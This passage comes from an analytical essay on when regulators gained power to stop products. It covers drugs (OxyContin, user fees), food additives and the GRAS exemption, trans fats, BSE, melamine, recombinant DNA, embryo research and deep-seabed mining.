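The FDA has always been small compared with the industry it regulates. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that much of its strength comes from its reputation among doctors, politicians, companies and the public. Kelsey's fame made it hard for a politician to side with a drug company against the agency. Companies also expect to submit more drugs for approval in future, so they have good reason to avoid a dispute over the current one.

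Carpenter thinks this reputation let the FDA shape ideas as well as decisions. Its officials were already considering whether drugs worked before the law required it, and they helped define the three phases of clinical trials, which regulators elsewhere adopted. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, draws attention to the less flattering side of his history, in which officials look for chances to expand their influence.

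An agency that depends on its reputation has a reason to resist capture by industry, since a scandal would damage the public's trust in it. It also has a reason to be too cautious, because newspapers report on people harmed by a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it could have saved them.

### OxyContin

The FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in December 1995. It let the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, state on the label that slow absorption was "believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. Purdue had no trials that showed this. Its sales staff used the claim to win over doctors who worried about addiction, and yearly sales grew from under $50 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion in 2000. Users soon learned to crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once.

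In 2001 the FDA had the sentence removed and added its strongest type of warning. Six years later a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding, the same offence that had allowed inspectors to seize the elixir. The affiliate agreed to pay about $600 million, and Purdue kept selling the drug.

This failure is hard to blame on late oversight, because the FDA had been able to block new drugs for decades before OxyContin. The agency had evidence that the drug relieved pain, but it didn't insist on evidence for the claim about abuse, and clinical trials are poor at showing how people will use a drug outside a trial. The official who oversaw the medical review later took a job at Purdue, which looks like capture but doesn't prove that the prospect of a job affected his decision.

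An older kind of rule worked better. When OxyContin came out, five states, including California, New York and Texas, had long required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy going to the state. Purdue marketed OxyContin less in those states. The economist Abby Alpert and colleagues found that overdose deaths grew more slowly there than elsewhere in the two decades after the drug's launch.

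### Who pays for the reviews

In the late 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to decide on a drug. Companies complained, and so did people with AIDS, who were dying while they waited. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay a fee with each application, and the FDA used the money to hire more reviewers. In return it promised to decide on most applications within a year, or within six months for the most important drugs. Review times had roughly halved by the end of the decade.

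A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't buy approval. The risk to the FDA's independence is less direct. Fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs, and the law expires every five years, so the FDA has to keep negotiating its targets with the industry that pays the fees. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs that were already on sale. Researchers have since tested whether drugs approved just before a deadline are less safe.

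Jacobs's rule that guardians should shun trading would count against such an arrangement. But Congress had not given the FDA enough money to review medicines quickly, and those delays harmed patients too.

| Product | First sale | First credible warning | First body able to stop it | What prompted that body | What later changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines in general | Before 1800 | By 1879 | FDA, 1938; power over labels only from 1906 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Proof that drugs work, 1962; user fees, 1992 |
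| Thalidomide in the US | Never; trial samples only | 1960, for nerve damage | FDA, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Control of trials, 1962 |
| Thalidomide in West Germany | 1957 | By 1960, for nerve damage | None before its withdrawal in 1961 | Not applicable | Approval before sale, under a law of 1976 |
| OxyContin in the US | 1996 | By 2000 | FDA, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Stronger warning, 2001; guilty plea, 2007 |

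Congress took 59 years after the first of those early bills to require approval before sale. Lobbying explains much of the delay, but even the reformers of 1933 didn't ask for it. Researchers also had no reliable way to show that a drug worked until randomised trials became established in the late 1940s. But they could test for poisons on animals, which would have been enough to stop the elixir.

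## Food: from adulteration laws to additives that makers approve themselves

Chemists could detect many of the poisons in food more than a century before the elixir deaths. In 1820 Friedrich Accum, a German chemist working in London, published *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food, and Culinary Poisons*. He described red lead in cheese, copper in pickles and alum in bread, explained how to test for them, and named traders whom the courts had convicted. The book sold a thousand copies in a month, but Parliament did nothing about food adulteration. Accum left the country the next year, after the Royal Institution accused him of tearing pages out of its library books.

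### Britain's two attempts at a law

British tax officers already prosecuted people who adulterated beer, tea and coffee, because the government taxed those goods and lost money when traders cheated. It had no such financial motive to police bread or sweets.

Gaps in science explain part of the delay. As late as 1850, the chancellor of the exchequer told Parliament that nobody could detect chicory in ground coffee. Arthur Hill Hassall, a London physician, detected it with a microscope. From 1851 *The Lancet* published his analyses of more than 2,000 samples, with the sellers' names. A parliamentary committee took evidence in 1855 and 1856, but there was still no law.

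In October 1858 a sweet-maker in Bradford sent out for "daft", a cheap powder such as plaster of Paris, to replace some of the sugar. The druggist's assistant supplied 12 pounds of arsenic by mistake. The sweets killed about 20 people and made some 200 ill, but the courts convicted nobody. Using plaster in sweets was normal practice, and an effective ban on it would have removed the sweet-maker's reason for buying the powder.

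Parliament passed its first general law against food adulteration in 1860, and it had almost no effect. Local authorities could choose whether to appoint a public analyst, and only a handful did. Many councillors were shopkeepers or needed shopkeepers' votes. No official collected samples, so a customer who suspected that milk was adulterated had to take it to the analyst and pay for the test. Even then, a court could convict the seller only if he had known about the adulteration, and he could usually blame his supplier.

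Under an 1872 law, inspectors went out to buy samples, and the Sale of Food and Drugs Act of 1875 fixed most of the other faults. Central government could now make a local authority appoint an analyst. Shopkeepers committed an offence if they sold food that was not what the customer had asked for, even if they didn't know it. Customs officers also began testing tea at the docks and could refuse to release it. This helped grocers, because courts had been fining them for selling tea that merchants had doctored in China. Analysts found fault with about a fifth of their samples in the late 1870s and about a tenth a decade later, though the samples weren't random.

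Britain got a workable law 55 years after Accum's warning and 17 years after the Bradford poisonings. The opposition came from thousands of small traders rather than any large company. Their strength came from their numbers and their even spread across the country, two of the sources that Callander lists.

### The American laws of 1906

From 1902, Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, tested the effects of borax, formaldehyde and other common preservatives by feeding them to groups of young men. The men, usually twelve at a time, ate all their meals in the department's basement, and newspapers called them the Poison Squad. Many lost their appetite or had headaches and stomach pains. According to Cronin (2025), in *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, Wiley believed that chemically treated food was giving every American "daily apothecary doses".

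Wiley's trials were weak by later standards. He had no separate comparison group, the men knew they were eating preservatives, and some of the doses were larger than in an ordinary diet. He was right to distrust borax, which American food companies are no longer allowed to use. He also wanted to ban sodium benzoate, but a board of scientists set up by President Roosevelt disagreed in 1909, and companies still put it in soft drinks. Heinz, which had learned to make ketchup without benzoate, supported him, and a ban would have hurt its competitors.

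Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meatpackers, as a book in February 1906. He wanted readers to pity the workers, but his descriptions of rotten meat disturbed them more. Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had written about the filth. On 30 June Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act and the Meat Inspection Act.

The meat law was much stronger than the food law. Federal inspectors worked inside the slaughterhouses, and a company could not send meat across state lines until they had passed it. This amounted to approval before sale for every carcass. Under the food law, officials had to catch a product already on the market and prove their case in court. In 1914 the Supreme Court ruled that flour containing an added poison was illegal only if the flour itself might injure someone.

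The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the largest packers wanted inspection, which may help explain why Congress gave meat inspectors so much power. Several European governments had banned American pork around 1880 because of a parasite, and Congress had introduced inspection in 1890 and 1891 largely to reopen those markets. A federal stamp reassured foreign buyers, and big companies could meet the inspectors' demands more easily than small ones. Sinclair complained in 1906 that the existing inspection served the packers.

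Kolko's argument fits the details of the law better than its timing. The packers fought a proposal to make them pay for the inspectors and put dates on their cans, and they won both points. But they had not asked for a stricter law before the book appeared. Sales fell after it came out, which gave them reason to accept one as the best way to win customers back. Whatever the packers' motives, inspectors could now stop their products.

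### An exemption for ingredients "generally recognized as safe"

For another half-century, officials had to prove that a food chemical was harmful. As Cronin explains, even the 1938 act, which required safety tests for new drugs, let manufacturers add a substance to food without telling anyone. The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 reversed this by requiring approval before sale.

The amendment was strict in some respects. According to *Secret Ingredients*, the FDA may consider only an additive's safety, not its benefits, and must ban any additive that causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. The cancer rule shows how a firm early rule can go wrong. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban, and researchers later concluded that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in people.

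Under an exemption in the amendment, a substance doesn't legally count as a food additive if qualified experts generally recognise its intended use as safe. *We are what we eat* explains that Congress had in mind ingredients such as vinegar and oils, which people had long eaten without harm. But the exemption also covers new substances, and the FDA has interpreted the law as letting each manufacturer decide for itself whether a substance qualifies.

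A company that uses this route gathers the evidence on its ingredient. The legal standard is the same as for an additive, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the key evidence must be public. The company then gets an opinion from a panel of experts, a consultant or one of its own employees. If the opinion is favourable, the company can start selling the ingredient, and notifying the FDA is voluntary.

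If the company does notify the FDA, the agency can reply that it has no questions or that the evidence is insufficient. The company can also ask the agency to stop the review and, according to *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023), still sell the ingredient. By March 2025 the FDA had finished with 1,215 notices. It had no questions about 961, found the evidence insufficient in 23, and stopped reviewing 231 at the company's request.

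Matouskova and colleagues examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020. In 30% of them, the company relied on its own employee's opinion, and in 57% it used a panel. Seven people filled 46% of the 732 panel seats. That may be because few toxicologists specialise in this work, and it doesn't prove that any of their judgments was wrong. But the companies choose and pay the experts, so an expert who often said no would probably get less work. The study also covers only companies that chose to let the FDA check their reasoning.

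Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have approved without telling the FDA. The most widely used estimate is 1,000, from a 2011 study based on industry interviews and public notices. Pew Charitable Trusts (2013) compared this with a total of more than 10,000 additives allowed in food. In *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a rule proposed in 2026, the FDA treats 1,000 as a minimum, assumes a maximum of 3,000 and uses the midpoint of 2,000. If that assumption is right, companies have notified the FDA of about 40% of the ingredients they judged safe. The midpoint also leaves out 1,740 flavourings that a trade association's panel has judged safe and that FDA regulations don't authorise.

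Some claims about the exemption are exaggerated. Cronin writes that 99% of the chemicals introduced in the past 25 years have never had a meaningful safety review. That can be true only if the FDA's reviews of voluntary notices don't count as meaningful.

The better-supported complaint is that the FDA finds out about problems late. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish, and the company that sold it blamed tara flour, a new ingredient. The FDA had never reviewed the flour before the outbreak, and it took two more years to announce that the flour did not qualify for the exemption.

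### Trans fats, from 1911 to 2018

Trans fats came under the exemption because companies had been using oils that contained them for decades by 1958. In 1911 Procter & Gamble began selling Crisco, a solid cooking fat made by adding hydrogen to cottonseed oil. The process, partial hydrogenation, keeps oil from going rancid but also creates trans fats. Companies treated these oils as generally recognised as safe, so no one had to test them.

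In the 1980s the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that campaigned on health, pressed restaurant chains to stop frying in beef fat. Many switched to partially hydrogenated oils, which CSPI then considered less harmful.

In 1990 the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan published a trial in which 59 healthy people ate three diets for three weeks each. The diet high in trans fats raised "bad" LDL cholesterol nearly as much as the one high in saturated fat, and lowered "good" HDL cholesterol. Large studies of people's diets soon linked trans fats to heart disease.

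CSPI asked the FDA in 1994 to require food labels to list trans fats. The FDA issued that rule in 2003 and enforced it from 2006. Denmark limited trans fats by law in 2003, and New York City voted in 2006 to remove them from restaurants. Fred Kummerow, a scientist who had studied trans fats since the 1950s, sued the FDA at the age of 98 for ignoring his petition. The FDA then ruled in 2015 that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe, and companies had to stop most uses by June 2018.

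Ignorance explains most of the delay before 1990 but little of the 25 years after it. The FDA could have acted at any time by showing that experts no longer agreed the oils were safe, without proving that they had injured anyone. Labels and local bans also did much to reduce consumption. By the FDA's estimate, the average American ate 4.6 grams of trans fat a day in 2003 and about 1 gram in 2012, three years before the ruling.

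### The attempt to close the exemption

GAO's *Food Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors, warned that companies could use the exemption without the FDA's approval or knowledge. The FDA kept notification voluntary when it completed its rules in 2016. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* found that the agency still had no full list of the ingredients in use.

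In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the FDA to explore ending self-approval. The rule the FDA proposed on 11 August 2026 is weaker, as NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026) points out. Companies would have to notify the FDA of the ingredients they judge safe but would not need its approval.

According to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification*, a company could start selling a new ingredient before notifying the FDA and keep selling it during the review. For an ingredient already on sale, it could send a short form without the safety evidence. The proposed rule adds no new penalty for companies that fail to notify. The FDA would only consider the failure when choosing which ingredients to investigate.

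Critics have called the proposal too weak. CSPI (2026) described it as an important step but said that the FDA would still lack complete information about chemicals already in food. Ronholm and Hansen (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, written for Consumer Reports, doubt that the agency has enough staff for the extra work. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* notes that the FDA had long opposed mandatory notices because of the resources they would take. Companies may object that the proposal is too strict, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a serious legal challenge.

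The FDA estimates the proposal's cost at about $10.5 million a year, which is small for an industry of this size. It could not quantify the benefits because it lacks data on how much illness these ingredients cause. In early December 2026 the proposal was still open for public comment, until 9 December, and the voluntary system remained in force.

New York's legislature tried to go further. Its bill would have banned three additives and made companies report the ingredients they had approved without telling the FDA. The state would have published these reports, including the companies' evidence. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously and the Assembly passed it by 106 votes to 32. Businesses and labour unions lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. Post Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026) quotes her reasons: food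 ingredients are a federal matter, the bill would cost the state millions of unbudgeted dollars, and the federal government was already taking steps. The cost was a real objection for a state agency, but the main federal step was a proposal that the FDA could still weaken or drop.

### Britain after BSE and China after melamine

British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. Cattle caught it from feed containing the remains of other cattle. The agriculture ministry banned such feed for cattle in 1988 and ordered companies to keep brains and spinal cords out of human food in 1989, but it enforced both rules poorly. In 1990 a pet cat died of a similar disease, a sign that BSE might spread to other species through food. Ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably infected people, and the human form has killed 178 people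 in Britain.

The ministry was supposed to help farmers as well as protect consumers, which made it a hybrid in Jacobs's sense. Many people blamed this conflict for the disaster, but the official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the ministry had not favoured farmers at consumers' expense. It found that officials had sincerely believed the risk was remote and had played it down because they feared a panic.

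Parliament separated the two duties anyway. The Food Standards Agency took over food safety in April 2000, with its own board and the right to publish its advice to ministers. Its staff inspect slaughterhouses and can stop meat from leaving them, while local councils inspect most other food businesses. The important bans against BSE came before the agency existed, so it can't take credit for ending the disease. In 2010 the government moved nutrition and some labelling policy in England back to ministries. After companies sold horsemeat as beef in 2013, the National Audit Office found that the 2010 change had caused confusion about who was in charge.

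In China, dealers who watered down milk hid it by adding melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, because the standard protein test measures nitrogen. Sanlu, a large dairy company, was receiving complaints about sick babies by December 2007. It told the city government in early August 2008, days before the Beijing Olympics, and the city waited more than a month to pass the warning on. About 300,000 children fell ill, and the government confirmed six deaths. The government had exempted Sanlu's products from routine inspection because Sanlu was a leading brand.

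The government abolished that exemption within days of the news. The Food Safety Law of February 2009, which officials had begun drafting before the scandal, banned such exemptions permanently and let consumers claim ten times the price of unsafe food. A stricter version in 2015 required companies to register each infant formula recipe with the national regulator before selling the formula.

China's regulator now has more power over infant formula than the FDA has over many new ingredients, but it is less independent than Britain's agency. Local officials often depend on the taxes and jobs that food companies provide, and outsiders can do little to make them act. In 2010 a court jailed Zhao Lianhai, the father of a sick child, after he organised other parents.

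Some of these bodies had the power to act long before they used it, so the table gives both dates where they differ.

| Product | First sale | First credible warning | First body able to stop it | What prompted that body | What later changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food in Britain | Before 1800 | 1820 | Local authorities, through the courts: 1860 on paper, 1875 in practice | Hassall's analyses and the Bradford poisoning | Food Standards Agency, 2000 |
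| US meat | Before 1800 | By 1880 | Agriculture Department: mainly exports from 1891, interstate sales from 1906 | Lost exports, then *The Jungle* | Wider coverage of sales within states, 1967 |
| US food additives | By the 1880s | By 1902 | Agriculture Department, through the courts, 1906; FDA approval, 1958 | Wiley's campaign, then hearings in Congress | Self-approval; mandatory notices proposed, 2026 |
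| Trans fats in the US | 1911 | 1990 | FDA: able to act from 1958, acted in 2015 | Hearings in Congress; later, a lawsuit | Labels, 2006; most uses ended, 2018 |
| British beef with BSE | By 1986 | By 1990 | Agriculture ministry, already in place; independent agency, 2000 | Human deaths, announced in 1996 | Some duties moved to ministries, 2010 |
| Chinese formula with melamine | By 2007 | 2007 | Quality inspectors, already in place, but Sanlu was exempt | Earlier food scandals | Exemptions banned, 2009; recipe registration, 2015 law |

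## Cases where rules came before the market

Companies sold food, medicines and shares for generations before officials had much power to stop them. The most likely exceptions, where rules came before the first product, are genetic engineering, research on human embryos and deep-seabed mining. How strongly they show that early oversight is possible depends on whether the rules covered the people who stood to profit and whether anyone could enforce them.

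### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents. His colleague Robert Pollack worried that the recombinant DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule this out, so he postponed the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

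By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could assess them. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Most agreed that the work should resume under strict precautions.

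The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required physical barriers, which ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on the way out, and biological barriers, which were weakened bacteria. For one class of experiments, researchers had to use a strain of which only one bacterium in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory.

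NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding money. Fredrickson, its director at the time, stresses in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines were not regulations and that NIH funded most but not all of the research. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own research, but companies that paid for their own laboratories could ignore them.

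Members of the next Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, and a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could extend the guidelines to everyone. Congress passed none of the bills. University scientists and their professional bodies did most of the lobbying that stopped them, since the industry barely existed. But in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for all such research in the city.

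Genentech, the first prominent firm in the field, was two months old when NIH issued the guidelines. In 1978 it was racing a Harvard team to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard scientists wanted to copy the human gene, which required the strictest containment, so they flew to England to use a military laboratory at Porton Down, where their experiment failed. Genentech and its academic partners built the gene from chemicals instead and succeeded that summer. Their method raised fewer safety concerns and needed much less containment. Genentech's shares more than doubled in price within an hour of going on sale in 1980, and its partner Eli Lilly began selling the insulin in 1982.

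Companies generally said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, but they were reluctant to send trade secrets to NIH, which had limited power to protect them. In 1986 the White House divided oversight of biotechnology products among the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agriculture Department, mostly under laws they already enforced. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* points out that the scientists at Asilomar had academic research in mind, and that the standards for commercial products came later.

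NIH had loosened the guidelines well before this, in January 1979, exempting many experiments and reducing the containment required for others. Experience had shown that the dangers were much smaller than people had feared, so commercial pressure explains little of this change. Fredrickson thought the original drafters should have consulted specialists in infectious disease, who knew how unlikely it was that a weakened laboratory strain could cause an epidemic. He also admitted that NIH had not built in a way to revise the guidelines, which stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while the science moved on. Critics of early rules warn about this kind of delay. Fredrickson accepted that people might one day regard the affair as "a social aberration", but he still thought caution was the right first response to an unknown risk.

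The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research came six years before the first sale of insulin made with the technique, and before firms had much money at stake. But they provided oversight only for publicly funded research, and NIH was also the main promoter of that research. The insulin itself needed approval under a 1938 medicines law, which Congress passed after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

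### Embryos and fertility clinics in Britain

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body. Robert Edwards, a British physiologist, and his colleagues reported doing this with human eggs in 1969, and critics objected for years before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe opened a private clinic in 1980, so British patients were paying for IVF two years before the government appointed a committee to study it.

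The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the committee, which had to consider "potential developments" as well as recent ones. It took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing body for fertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

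Parliament took another six years to act. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* reports a lecture about this period by Peter Braude, an embryo researcher who lobbied MPs at the time. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the gynaecologists' professional college set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and issued licences but had no legal power. That February, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research and required a minister's permission for IVF. Opponents stopped the bill only by making long speeches until the time for debate ran out.

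After that vote, a ban was a real possibility, so researchers had good reason to want a regulator. *The embryo as moral work object* describes the creation of a licensing authority as crucial to passing the law, since it made the research publicly accountable. In 1990, doctors in London showed they could test embryos for inherited disease before pregnancy, which gave MPs a concrete benefit to weigh. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took over licensing in 1991.

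The 14-day limit is a bright line, a rule people can apply without making a judgment. Research must stop after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks where the body will begin to form, and by then an embryo can no longer split into twins. People who disagree about the moral status of an embryo can still agree about whether 14 days have passed. If the rule had instead banned using embryos that were "too developed", people would have had the same argument again over every experiment.

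The limit also did little to constrain research when Parliament adopted it. An American government board had proposed the same limit in 1979, and *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains that scientists then struggled to keep embryos alive at all, so two weeks seemed ample. Researchers did not get close to the limit until 2016.

Creating or using a human embryo outside the body is a crime unless the HFEA has licensed it, whereas most activities are legal until a law forbids them. According to *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland*, the HFEA inspects a clinic before licensing it, returns for scheduled and unannounced visits, and can revoke the licence. Clinics must also report every treatment and its result. Doctors and embryo researchers may sit on the HFEA, but they cannot chair it or make up a majority.

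The law covers an activity rather than a list of techniques, so the HFEA could apply it to methods that did not exist in 1990. In September 2015 the biologist Kathy Niakan applied to edit the genes of human embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. The work needed a licence and was subject to the 14-day limit, and the law already forbade placing an edited embryo in a womb (*Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing*). The HFEA approved the research in February 2016.

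The Act has proved less adequate in other respects. Braude said it contained little about patient care because its drafters expected the National Health Service to pay for most IVF. By 2023 the service was paying for only about a quarter of treatment cycles, and the HFEA has no power over what private clinics charge. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, noted in June 2026 that scientists now have to destroy embryos they could keep alive for longer, and the HFEA wants to extend the Act's time limit. No British law governs the structures resembling early embryos that scientists can grow from stem cells. The council advises against treating these structures as embryos, because a similar reading of the law in Australia has practically halted the research there.

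Britain used the same Act to regulate fertility clinics about eleven years after they began selling treatment and gene editing in embryos decades before any sale.

### Mining the deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps called nodules cover large areas of the ocean floor and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed making the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted this principle in 1982. Under the convention, no country can claim any part of that seabed, and countries must share the economic benefits of mining it.

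The International Seabed Authority began work when the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took effect in 1994. By then governments had changed the terms to satisfy rich countries, for example by dropping a requirement that mining companies share their technology. Several groups of companies had tested equipment in the 1970s but lost interest as metal prices fell.

A company needs sponsorship from a member country and a contract with the Authority. The Authority has issued rules for exploration but is still negotiating the rules for commercial mining, which it has never authorised (Research Institute for Sustainability, *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*, 2026). In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, used a treaty clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the mining rules, but the deadline passed without an agreement. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted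 a moratorium or pause (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026).

In 1989 German scientists ploughed a patch of seabed off Peru, and when researchers returned 26 years later the tracks were still visible and much of the life had not recovered. In Gans's terms, learning by doing is risky in seabed mining because nobody could reverse the damage. But the Authority is what Jacobs would have called a hybrid of guardian and business. Its purposes include organising mining as well as protecting the environment, and the convention provides for it to have a mining business of its own.

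The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* lists two exploration licences from 1984, both now held by Lockheed Martin, and no permits for commercial mining as of July 2026.

President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing of seabed mining on 24 April 2025. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through an American subsidiary. Two of its other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, held exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for exploration and mining together, with one environmental study for both. The Metals Company's combined application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up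 from roughly 25,000 in its first, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

NOAA accepted that application as complete in August and took public comments until 19 October. In September conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the company, saying the agency had not released the studies behind it (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

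The Authority has struggled to respond. In January 2026 its secretary-general wrote to 21 contractors asking about possible breaches of their obligations. All 21 reported no breaches, and The Metals Company's two subsidiaries then sued the Authority over the inquiry. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases to reach the international tribunal's seabed chamber. In July the chamber told the Authority to explain its procedures to the companies and told both sides not to make the dispute worse, but it has not yet decided who is right. The Authority's members reaffirmed that it alone may regulate mining in international waters, but they could not agree even to ask the tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the convention.

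Greenpeace alleges that the subsidiaries gathered data under their contracts with the Authority and that the parent company used the data to apply to the United States. If so, the company prepared its claim through the international regulator and then took it to a national one that promised a faster answer. Callander worried about firms shopping for a regulator within one country, and it is easier for them to shop between countries.

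The American side can argue that a country is not ordinarily bound by a treaty it has refused to join, though most members say that the common heritage principle binds everyone. Contractors can also fairly complain that the regulator has worked on a mining code since 2000 without finishing it. The delay has discouraged even exploration, on which many contractors have spent far less than they planned. The administration says it wants to secure minerals that the United States would otherwise buy from rivals, so the pressure on the Authority comes from competition between states as well as from a company's pursuit of profit.

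Those profits are still speculative. In November 2026 the United States also held its first sale of seabed mining leases in its own waters, off American Samoa, where the Authority has no role. One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The prospect of money was enough to put the Authority in trouble before anyone had sold a commercial cargo of nodules.

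| Technology | First sale | First credible warning | First body able to stop it | What prompted that body | What later changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering in the US | 1982 | By 1973 | NIH, 1976, for research it funded; FDA, 1938, for medicines | Scientists' own concern; Elixir Sulfanilamide | Guidelines loosened, 1979; products divided among agencies, 1986 |
| IVF and embryo research in Britain | By 1980 | Before 1978 | HFEA, 1991 | First IVF birth, Warnock report and threat of a ban | Law revised, 2008; embryo models left outside it |
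| Deep-seabed mining | None yet | By 1980 | NOAA, 1980, for US companies; Seabed Authority, 1994, for its members' companies | Hopes of a mining boom; common heritage principle | Terms eased, 1994; US licensing drive, 2025 |

### What the early cases have in common

All three technologies began with few people and little profit. The biologists numbered only a few hundred, few enough to meet in one place and know each other. Embryo research produced nothing to sell, and nodules cost more to raise than they were worth. The same was true of two weapons cases. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came before any nuclear industry, and no large company depended on blinding lasers.

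NIH's power depended on public funding, so it could not last once investors could pay for the same experiments. British lawmakers avoided this problem by requiring a licence for the activity itself, whoever paid for it. That is probably the main reason the HFEA still governs a mostly private industry. The HFEA has also survived several proposals to abolish or merge it (Cave, 2023, *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*).

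Shared moral limits mattered less than one might expect. Britons never agreed about the morality of embryo research, but Parliament set a 14-day limit that people could accept for different reasons. The scientists at Asilomar were worried about safety, and they and their laboratory staff would have been the first to fall ill.

In each case the rules also gave something to the people they restricted. The NIH guidelines helped biologists hold off local bans, and the HFEA protected embryo researchers from another Powell bill. Mining companies needed a guarantee of sole rights to a site before they could raise money. In *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, Mulgan draws on human fertilisation and biotechnology to argue that public institutions can earn the trust a new industry needs to grow. He blames a lack of trust for slowing genetically modified crops. The seabed dispute suggests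 a limit to this argument, because the Authority had much less to give mining companies once the United States offered to guarantee a site on easier terms.

These conditions do not guarantee early rules. American IVF also began with a few doctors and strong moral objections, and an American board proposed the 14-day limit before Warnock did. But Congress never created a licensing body for clinics, and its main law on IVF clinics, passed in 1992, deals mostly with reporting success rates.

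### What case histories can show

Genetic engineering and seabed mining are close enough to being counterexamples to refute the claim that oversight always comes late. They cannot show how often oversight comes early, because they were chosen as examples of early oversight.

The histories of medicines, food and finance have the opposite bias, because disasters leave the fullest records. Suppose that 40 out of 100 technologies get early oversight and 60 get it late. If disasters happen in 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, there will be 2 disasters with early oversight and 18 with late oversight. Someone who studied only the disasters would find that oversight came late in 90% of cases, when the true figure is 60%. The bias exaggerates how common late oversight is, but late oversight is still harmful in this example, which assumes that early oversight works. A fairer estimate would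 need a list of technologies chosen without considering how they turned out, with the same starting point for each.

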